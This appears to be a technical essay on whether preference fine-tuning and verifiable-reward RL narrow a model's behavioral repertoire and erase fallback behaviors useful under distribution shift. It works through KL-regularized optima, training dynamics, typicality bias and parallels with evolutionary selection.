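# Does preference fine-tuning erode the behavioral repertoire needed under distribution shift?

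## Fine-tuning, behavioral repertoires and distribution shift

Preference fine-tuning further trains a model that has learned to imitate a large body of examples, so that it produces outputs people prefer. It turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and related methods improve image generators and robots. It tends to make models better at their task but less varied in how they do it. The lost variety may include behaviors the model would need if its circumstances changed.

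Suppose a robot arm has to touch a ball behind an obstacle. The demonstrations it learned from pass the obstacle on the left about as often as on the right, so it learns both routes. Engineers then reward the arm for finishing quickly. Because the left route is slightly shorter, the arm goes left every time after enough of this training. If a box later blocks the left route, the right route would still work, but the arm may not have retained any usable trace of it.

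Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, fine-tuned a simulated arm on a task much like this one, and it kept both routes under all four fine-tuning setups. On a harder task, with 24 routes around a set of obstacles, the arm could reliably follow 20 routes before fine-tuning but only an average of between one and about six afterwards, depending on the setup. This was probably because the training favored shorter paths. The arm's overall success rate rose from 94% to 98% or more, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the loss of routes.

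### How a policy comes to have several modes

For each situation, a *policy* assigns probabilities to the actions a system might take, such as arm movements or continuations of a text. The *base policy* is the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. A *mode* is a distinct way of acting, such as going left, that has substantial probability under the policy.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, define precisely when a robot policy represents a mode of behavior. In a situation s, the valid actions fall into sets C₁, …, C_K with gaps between them, and the policy represents mode k when it gives C_k a probability above a threshold τ. Two people who choose different values of τ can therefore disagree about whether a behavior is lost. For example, a route that the arm takes once in a thousand runs is present at τ = 0.0001 and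 absent at τ = 0.05.

The *behavioral repertoire* is the set of distinct, competent behaviors that a policy can produce with usable probability. Incompetent behaviors do not count, however varied they are, so an arm that only flails has no repertoire. A *fallback behavior* is one in the repertoire that is rarely the best choice in training conditions but works when the usual one fails, as the right-hand route does here.

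A policy trained by imitation gets its modes from the demonstrations. Standard imitation training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions. Datres and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the policy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the direction that imitation uses, the divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for something the demonstrators did approaches zero, so training penalizes the policy heavily for leaving out a demonstrated route.

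The model must be able to produce more than one answer. If the training examples go around an obstacle on both the left and the right, a network that outputs a single action and is trained with squared error learns to output the average, which leads straight into the obstacle. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement, so different noise can lead to different movements. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block, it went around the block on the left in some runs and on the right in others, without switching sides during a run.

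A language model learns from demonstrations by everyone who wrote its training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that these people had very different goals and skills, so the model learns common programming mistakes along with good code, and popular misconceptions along with facts. Some of a base model's variety is therefore not worth recovering if fine-tuning removes it.

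Before attributing a missing behavior to fine-tuning, researchers also have to show that the base policy had it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies on the T-block task with equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations. Even without fine-tuning, an average of 97.6% of a policy's runs went in a single direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way in 50 runs. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, looked for distinct modes at symmetric or ambiguous moments in three common robot tasks and found a single cluster of actions each time. Replacing the sampled action with an average of 64 samples lowered the score on the T-block task only from 0.97 to 0.95, whereas an average that lay between two good routes would have done much worse.

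### RLHF, DPO and verifiable-reward RL

Rafailov and colleagues summarize the usual three steps of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). First, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to score answers. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the higher the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Finally, reinforcement learning raises the model's expected score minus a *KL penalty*, which is β times the model's KL divergence from a reference copy.

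The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers that the reward model can judge. Rafailov and colleagues also credit it with preventing "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". How far it can do so depends on β and on the rewards, as the known formula for the best policy under this objective shows. The reference model is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning on the example answers, so the penalty does not protect anything that step has already removed.

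Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the other, with larger updates when the model currently ranks the two wrongly. A good answer can therefore lose probability just because it was paired with a better one.

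*Verifiable-reward RL* doesn't use preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under the name RLVR, keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a verification function, such as a check of the final answer to a math problem. Training raises the probability of solutions that pass the check and lowers the probability of those that fail. All correct solutions get the same reward, so in principle many correct methods could remain in use, but the most common one tends to displace the others. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that one model's variety on grade-school math problems fell during this stage by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. They attributed the loss to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy.

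Much of the evidence about narrowing comes from supervised fine-tuning or task rewards, which makes it hard to tell how much preference fine-tuning contributes. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, through several stages of training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only another 4 percentage points in DPO, a preference fine-tuning method. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 points in DPO. Researchers who compared the models only before and after training would have blamed preference fine-tuning for losses that mostly happened earlier.

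Supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can move a model toward the variety of its target data, whether the model starts with too little variety or too much. In robotics, Longhini and colleagues used task rewards throughout, not preferences. *PrefPI* (2026) used preferences and found that a more varied starting policy could be steered further and more reliably. That result concerns the value of variety during fine-tuning, not how much variety remains afterward. Results from one kind of training are at best suggestive about another, so each study needs a label for the kind it used.

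### What can change after training

*Distribution shift* is a difference between training and use. The inputs may change, for example when glare washes out the image from the arm's camera. The environment may work differently because a box is in the way or a joint has seized up. What counts as success may also change, as when nothing blocks the left side but somebody now sits there and wants the arm to keep its distance.

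Longhini and colleagues tested one change of each kind: they added noise to sensor readings, disabled a leg joint on a four-legged robot and moved the goals. However, their fine-tuned policies trained under those altered conditions, so the results show how policies adapt through further training and are little evidence of how they handle a change without it. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the setup the hypothesis requires. Its agents train in one environment and then face another with the same possible states and actions but altered dynamics or rewards. The paper gives the example of a forest where the shortest path becomes impassable, but a walker who remembers a longer path can still get through.

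A spare route helps with some shifts more than others. Under glare, both routes remain open but the arm struggles to see the obstacle, so knowing the right-hand route gives it no obvious advantage. When the box blocks the left-hand route, the arm needs the right-hand one. But an arm that picks sides at random still hits the box half the time, so it has to notice the box or get another try. Kumar and colleagues allow for more tries by having the agent test each of its learned behaviors once in the new environment and keep the one that scores best.

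### Measuring variety

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. A robot arm that goes left and right equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that goes left 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. Entropy doesn't measure whether the arm reaches its goal. *Mode coverage* takes success into account, because it is the share of known modes that a policy can carry out reliably. Longhini and colleagues set the threshold at 80% success.

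Entropy and mode coverage can give opposite results. Before fine-tuning, the arm in the two-route task chose each side almost equally often, so its entropy was near the maximum. But it reached the ball only about a third of the time, and it covered neither of the two modes. After fine-tuning, it covered both. If a repertoire consists of competent behaviors, fine-tuning made that arm's repertoire larger. However, measuring mode coverage requires a list of the modes, which is available for a simulated obstacle course but not for open-ended text.

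Work on language models leans instead on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, while its fine-tuned version solves one of them on 90% of attempts and the other never. Averaged over the two problems:

| | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@16 |
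|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 52% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The fine-tuned model is far better for a user who wants one answer. From seven attempts on, the base model is ahead, because it still has some chance on both problems. (Plugging a measured success rate into the formula gives estimates that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) corrects this by recording more than k attempts and computing the chance that k of them, drawn without replacement, include a success.)

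Real models often, but not always, cross over in this way after RL with verifiable rewards. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) lists some work that interprets the crossover as a sign that training only reweights what the base model could already do, and other work in which prolonged training keeps the tuned model ahead. An average can also hide losses on some problems that are offset by gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems at 256 attempts each and found that during training the model became able to solve some but could no longer solve others.

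Pass@k measures success, so it reflects variety only indirectly. On the grade-school problems, all the Olmo models that Karouzos and colleagues tested reached 94–97% at 16 attempts, even those whose answers had become nearly uniform. So when a study reports *diversity collapse*, meaning a large fall in the variety of a policy's outputs during training, it matters a lot which measure fell.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

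The idea that preference fine-tuning erodes behaviors a system will need bundles together four claims, and each can fail while the ones before it hold:

1. Fine-tuning narrows the policy.
2. The narrowing removes competent behaviors and not only errors.
3. The system cannot easily get those behaviors back.
4. Those behaviors would have helped under distribution shift.

When fine-tuning narrows a model's range of answers, it may only be removing wrong ones. If a model gives sixteen different answers to a sum, at least fifteen are wrong. To separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of useful variety, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among its correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss in variety remained on a test of following checkable instructions, but less than 10% remained on a standard programming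 test. Whether fine-tuning removed useful variety therefore depends heavily on the task, even within one family of models.

A behavior that has stopped appearing may be gone or only rare, and it is hard to tell which by ordinary sampling. A route with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from 1,024 test runs about nine times in ten. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested this more directly on models trained with verifiable-reward RL. It gave each trained model only the first calculation from math solutions that the base model had found but the trained model no longer sampled. The trained model went on to a valid solution in 85% of cases on grade-school problems and 71% on harder ones. It could therefore still complete most of these methods, even though it had stopped taking the first step itself. This helps when someone knows which first step to supply, but it is less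 help to a system that meets a new situation on its own.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF made language models much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, but that the RLHF models handled new inputs better, especially as those inputs moved further from the training data. This is evidence against the hypothesis that variety helps, since it suggests that a less varied policy can be more robust. But they compared the RLHF models with supervised ones, not with equally capable RLHF models that had kept their variety, and they tested changed inputs, not blocked routes.

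Kumar and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that a varied behavioral repertoire helps under distribution shift, but they did not test whether fine-tuning erodes it. Their agents coped better with obstacles, sudden forces and motor failures when they could choose among several distinct behaviors, which they had learned from scratch with a bonus for making the behaviors different. A test of the whole hypothesis would start with a base policy that has a proven fallback, fine-tune it on preferences, block the usual route, and compare the result with an equally capable policy that had kept the fallback.

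## What the training objective predicts about lost behaviors

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution that shows how much probability each behavior would keep if training worked perfectly. In this solution, the probability of a fallback behavior never drops to zero, but it can become so low that nobody would ever see the behavior.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

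Take a single situation, and write π(y) for the probability of behavior y and r(y) for its reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π_base(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence from the base policy, or from whichever reference model the developers use. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the maximum in a few lines. Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

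J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression in the inner brackets does not sum to 1 over all behaviors. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so only the last term matters. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. Perfect training multiplies each behavior's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

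Z cancels when we compare two behaviors a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_base(a)/π_base(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Each time the reward gap between two responses widens by β, the odds of producing the higher-reward response rather than the other increase by a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

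Suppose a robot arm has three ways to reach a ball, A, B and C. The base policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and in training they earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. C is a slow detour that would still work if something blocked the other two.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward | Expected attempts if only C works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.86 | 10 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 67% | 28% | 5% | 0.90 | 20 |
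| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 94% | 6% | 0.005% | 0.99 | about 19,000 |

The last column assumes that the arm keeps trying without noticing the obstruction or learning from its failures. At β = 1 the detour takes twice as many attempts as before, which may be tolerable. At β = 0.1 it takes too many to be useful on a real robot. B does much better because its training reward was close to A's. If only B works, the expected number of attempts rises from about 3 to 16. The formula therefore reduces the probability of low-reward behaviors the most, and by definition a fallback behavior seldom earns the highest reward in training.

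*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the base policy does, and concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak. C still satisfies it with a probability of 0.005%, which Datres and colleagues' definition would count as lost even with a threshold of one in 10,000.

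Still, the penalty keeps the best policy from putting all its probability on whatever earns the most reward, a problem that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse. The penalized optimum has the form of Bayes's rule, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Choosing a low β means treating the reward as very strong evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the base policy, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

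### Reverse and forward KL

The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL divergence, which weights each behavior by how often the fine-tuned policy uses it. A behavior the policy has stopped using therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty. The *forward* KL divergence, which imitation training minimizes, weights each behavior by how often the base policy used it, so dropping one makes the divergence large.

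Many researchers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse seen in several training methods to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition is misleading because it comes from cases where the model is too simple to match its target. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so minimizing reverse KL settles it on one peak, while forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to match both peaks reaches the same answer with either KL. That answer depends on the shape of the target, which in turn depends on the rewards, the base policy, β and the choice of penalty.

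With a forward-KL penalty, they show that the target is

π(y) = β·π_base(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. As β falls, Λ approaches the highest reward and the best behavior takes nearly everything. So a forward-KL penalty can specify a concentrated policy too.

How quickly a fallback behavior loses probability as β falls still matters a great deal. With the same three behaviors and β = 0.1, the forward-KL target is about 88% A, 11% B and 1.2% C, so producing C takes around 87 attempts, compared with 19,000 under the reverse-KL optimum. At β = 0.001, it takes about 8,000 attempts under forward KL and a number with more than 300 digits under reverse KL. The same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, because they measure different quantities. But C's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward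 KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that neither penalty guarantees variety, but their claim that the type of penalty is secondary seems too strong for behaviors with low training rewards.

Training also does not fully reach the objective's optimum. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during reinforcement learning on language models. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, which was part of the training objective, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. At the exact optimum in the example above, by contrast, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the forward KL about 40-fold and the reverse KL about 16-fold. The models in *ARMOR* may therefore have dropped behaviors that the optimum would have kept.

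### When every correct answer earns the same

In verifiable-reward RL, two correct answers usually get the same reward, so their relative odds are the same under the optimal policy as under the base policy, whatever the value of β. If the base policy uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a form of collapse because they call a target multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A rare correct method stays rare relative to a common one, and lowering β doesn't change that. Their objection is fair if the goal is a varied set of solutions. But the result is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning erodes what the base policy could do, because probability moves from wrong answers to right ones and every correct method becomes more common in absolute terms. A fallback that passes the checker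 should therefore become more likely under ideal training.

Real training often does worse than the optimum. In a small test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer equally as long as the format was right. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run with ordinary training ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored. The optimum would have kept the base model's odds between the two answers, so a run that settles on the less likely one has clearly not reached it. The training process itself must cause some of the narrowing.

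### How training narrows a policy further

One cause is that training can only reward answers it has sampled. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this *selection bias*. In their model, developers draw a limited set of answers from the base policy, give the correct ones a reward of 1, and leave everything else at 0. With 16 samples, a correct method that the base policy uses 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of appearing, but one it uses 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. If the rare method doesn't appear, it gets the same reward as a wrong answer. At β = 0.1, the gap between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 multiplies the odds against it by about 22,000. A competent but unusual behavior could plausibly vanish this way even when the checker would have accepted it.

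Gai and colleagues also describe a *reinforcement bias*, in which a correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its base probability. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that the multiplicative update neglects rare but correct solutions. If training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5, an answer at 40% gains 20 percentage points and one at 4% gains 2. Selection bias can explain why the mix of correct answers narrows, but reinforcement bias can't by itself, because the ratio between the two answers is still ten to one.

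Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at what happens during training when there is no KL penalty. They assign each outcome i an adjustable score, from which a softmax function computes its probability p_i, and they follow gradient ascent on the average reward. The *advantage* a_i of an outcome is its reward minus the current average. Its score then rises at the rate p_i·a_i, so the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

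p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

The factor p_i appears because the policy samples outcome i with probability p_i. As a result, training can increasingly favor the more likely of two equally good outcomes. Suppose the policy takes route A with probability 0.6, route B with probability 0.3, and route C with probability 0.1, and that A and B earn a reward of 1 while C earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.1. A's score rises at a rate of 0.06 and B's at 0.03, so the log-odds of A over B grow at a rate of 0.03 even though the two routes are equally good.

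The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the log-odds grow linearly with the difference in reward, so the odds diverge exponentially and collapse is inevitable. The theorem does not quite support this. In the example, A and B have equal rewards and their odds still change, but as the failing route disappears, their advantages shrink toward zero and the drift slows. If both routes always succeed and there is no third, the odds do not change. Log-odds that grow steadily at the rate r_i − r_j follow from the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, but under that equation equally rewarded types keep their odds. Sinha and colleagues have shown that common outcomes gain on rarer ones because they are common, which is important, but how fast this happens and whether collapse is inevitable depend on the case.

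They acknowledge that a KL penalty also works against this drift, but say it needs careful tuning. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, did not prevent the drift in one of their experiments. On a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. They trained the policy with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of a group. The policy found both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its runs went to the one with more paths.

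### Changing the target

If the objective specifies a narrow policy, engineers can change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues propose *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). It picks a threshold for what counts as a good answer, and then, among the good answers in a batch, chooses the one the base policy finds most likely as an anchor, z. Every good answer y gets a new reward,

r(z) + β·(log π_base(z) − log π_base(y))

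so rarer good answers earn a larger bonus. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels the answer's base probability, and all good answers end up equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the factor p_i from the drift. Without a KL penalty, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Applied to the robot arm, the two methods give very different targets:

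| | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, β = 0.1 | 94% | 6% | 0.005% | 0.99 |
| MARA, threshold 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 0.003% | 0.90 |
| MARA, threshold 0.2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0.7, MARA preserves B but makes C even rarer than ordinary training does, because C's low training reward excludes it from the protected group. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 protects C, but the arm takes the slow detour a third of the time. Inverse probability scaling keeps C at 10%, but its mean reward is slightly below the base policy's, and it would not protect a behavior that received no reward in training. A method that uses only training rewards can preserve several good ways of doing the current task, but it cannot identify which low-reward behaviors will be useful later.

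In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give the two answers almost equally often while still getting the format right. The results were less clear on open-ended chat prompts, where GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted the meaningfully distinct answers per prompt. The base model averaged 4.01, ordinary GRPO 3.96, and MARA 4.14 or 4.62 depending on the type of KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so ordinary GRPO had caused no clear loss that MARA could repair. On a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning, MARA did no better than GRPO, and both were below the base model. In a drug design task, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules (for example, 6,834 instead of 6,569), but they did not clearly cover more structural types.

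Sinha and colleagues report larger gains on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured the share of valid answers it found. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their correction raised this share from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. They also tested molecule design against REINVENT, the baseline GX-Chen and colleagues used. On one task, REINVENT found one high-scoring molecule, and the correction raised this to 1,478. But REINVENT found over 5,400 in GX-Chen and colleagues' test, which used a task of the same name and the same score threshold, so the size of the gain reflects the setup more than the method.

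Their method balances outcomes, and on the grid the policy still narrowed to a few representative paths to each endpoint. If a robot arm can reach the same ball by going left or right, the method would not protect the spare route unless engineers defined the routes themselves as outcomes. The method also relies on counting how often each outcome appears in a group of samples, which is hard when there are very many possible outcomes or when they vary continuously.

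Gai and colleagues change the reward only for correct answers, by subtracting c·log π_base(y), where c sets the strength. At the optimum, each correct answer's probability is then proportional to π_base(y)^(1 − c/β), which shrinks the differences in probability among correct answers and removes them at c = β. They report that a version of this method improved both pass@1 and pass@k on every model and dataset they tried, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also found that rewarding variety among all answers, right or wrong, helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on MATH500, a set of competition problems that have few solutions each. This is some evidence that variety helps mainly where several approaches work.

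### Typicality bias

So far the rewards have been given, and the trouble came from how training uses them. Preference data adds another problem, because people seem to favor familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and connect it to psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They model the reward as

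r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_base(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures how much raters favor text that the base model finds likely. The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out. Substituting the rest into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

This is Gai and colleagues' correction with the sign reversed. If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and training exaggerates the base policy's existing differences. Suppose two answers are equally useful, and the base model gives one six times as often as the other. With an exponent of 2, the odds rise from 6 to 1 to 36 to 1.

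*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checks whether the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, also got the higher helpfulness rating. More typical answers tended to be rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both with standard errors of 0.07. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical has 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being judged more helpful.

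The estimate α = 0.57 should not be put directly into the exponent, because it uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which can be hundreds of times larger. The odds ratio is safer to use. In the standard model of preferences, odds of 1.42 correspond to a reward gap of about 0.35. If a reward model learned that gap accurately, the optimum would multiply the odds of the more typical answer by 1.42 at β = 1 and by about 33 at β = 0.1.

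The evidence that raters prefer likely text is fairly strong. Across four preference datasets and five base models, the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, however, so that dataset can't show what people prefer. The preference for likely text is also less clearly a bias. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organization, and clear writing may be both more likely under a language model and more helpful, so part of α could reflect real quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that, whatever the cause, collecting more ratings from the same kind of raters would not remove the effect, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

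Preference fine-tuning can erode unusual behaviors through typicality bias, which doesn't affect RL with verifiable rewards. A program that checks the final answer gives a strange but correct solution full marks, while a human rater may mark it down. Under ideal training, a checker therefore leaves the relative odds of equally good behaviors unchanged, while raters shift them toward the more typical ones. The prompting method that the paper is named after recovers some of the variety without retraining, which suggests that the odds have changed more than the underlying ability.

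### Situations outside the training data

All of these derivations treat each situation separately, as if the policy were a table with one row of probabilities per situation. They are therefore informative about only some kinds of distribution shift. For example, if something the arm's camera cannot see blocks routes A and B, the input is the same as in training, so the arm uses the same row of the table and the figure of 19,000 attempts applies.

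If the camera can see the obstruction, the arm faces an input that may never have appeared in training, and the objective contains no reward for it. If the policy were a table with a separate row for each input, fine-tuning would leave that row unchanged, and the detour would keep its original 10% probability. But a neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so practice with clear paths also changes what the arm does when it sees a box. It might still go left, as it learned to on clear paths, or it might have become better at steering around things in general. The formulas don't describe how training in one situation affects behavior in another, so they can't predict how much of that 10% would remain.

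## What evolutionary theory says about selection and variation

Natural selection makes fitter types more common in a population, much as fine-tuning makes rewarded behaviors more common in a policy. The basic equation of selection has the same solution as the RLHF objective. Biologists have worked out when a population does better by keeping types that are rarely the best, but their results apply to a policy only under certain conditions.

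### The replicator equation

Suppose type i makes up a share p_i of a population and has *fitness* f_i, the rate at which it multiplies. The *replicator equation* gives the change in its share:

dp_i/dt = p_i·(f_i − f̄)

where f̄ is the population's average fitness. Types that are fitter than average spread, and the rest decline. Dividing by p_i gives the change in log p_i, and subtracting the same expression for another type j removes the average:

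d log(p_i/p_j)/dt = f_i − f_j

If the fitnesses are constant, the log-odds change at a steady rate, so

p_i(t) = p_i(0)·exp(f_i·t) / Z(t)

where Z(t) makes the shares sum to 1.

The optimum of the RLHF objective is π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The two formulas match if the base policy is the initial population, reward is fitness, and t = 1/β. The robot arm with routes A, B and C therefore behaves like a population that starts at 60%, 30% and 10%, with fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. C's share falls to 5% after one unit of time, which corresponds to β = 1, and to 0.005% after ten units, which corresponds to β = 0.1. Weakening the KL penalty is equivalent to letting selection run for longer.

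However, the two processes match only in their end results. Selection with constant fitness continues until the fittest type has almost entirely taken over, whereas fine-tuning with a fixed β has its optimum at t = 1/β, however many steps developers run. That limit disappears if the penalty is on distance from the current policy instead of the base policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that each update of size η then multiplies a behavior's probability by exp(η·advantage), before rescaling. With fixed rewards, n such updates are equivalent to selection for a time t = nη, which grows without limit.

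Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, shows that Bayesian updating also follows the replicator equation, with the likelihood in place of fitness. But *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) cautions that many systems with proportional growth and normalization have this form without sharing a mechanism, and that the match with Bayes's rule holds only for selection without mutation in infinite populations. The arithmetic of selection therefore applies to the RLHF optimum, but other biological results need their own justification.

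### Where training departs from the equation

In ordinary policy-gradient training, the extra factor of p_i that Sinha and colleagues identified favors common behaviors over equally good rare ones. Rad and colleagues derive the consequence for GRPO. In their model, a method's share of correct answers grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the methods' shares. If three equally good methods have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the threshold is 38%, so only the most common method gains, and it eventually displaces the others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that, without a KL penalty, training collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

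When no method starts ahead, chance can decide which one comes to dominate. Rad and colleagues compare the randomness of sampling a limited group of answers to *genetic drift*, the random change in a population's makeup that comes from having a limited number of parents. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small simulation in which three correct answers started with equal probabilities. GRPO still collapsed onto one of them, because sampling gave it a small lead and the extra factor enlarged that lead.

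The same factor makes recovery slow. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, soon switched to tails. An ordinary policy gradient adapted more slowly because by then it rarely played tails. In a version with a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant.

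The difference can be very large for a fallback behavior. Suppose its probability has dropped to one in 10,000, and after conditions change it earns a reward of 1 while every other behavior earns 0. Under the replicator equation, its log-odds against the usual behavior rise at a rate of 1. Under a plain policy gradient with the same step size, they rise at a rate of about 0.0002, 5,000 times slower. Evolutionary theory therefore overestimates how quickly further training would restore a rare behavior.

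### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his *fundamental theorem of natural selection* in 1930. As Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, explains it, the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. "Additive" means that the variance includes the separate average effects of genes but leaves out the effects of particular combinations. For types that copy themselves exactly and have constant fitness, the theorem follows from the replicator equation in one line:

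df̄/dt = Σ f_i·p_i·(f_i − f̄) = Var(f)

Selection works faster when fitness varies more across the population, and in the long run it uses up that variation. In the robot-arm example, the variance in reward falls from 0.056 under the base policy to 0.0024 at the optimum for β = 0.1. But if the better of two types starts at 1% of the population, the variance in fitness rises until that type reaches half, then falls.

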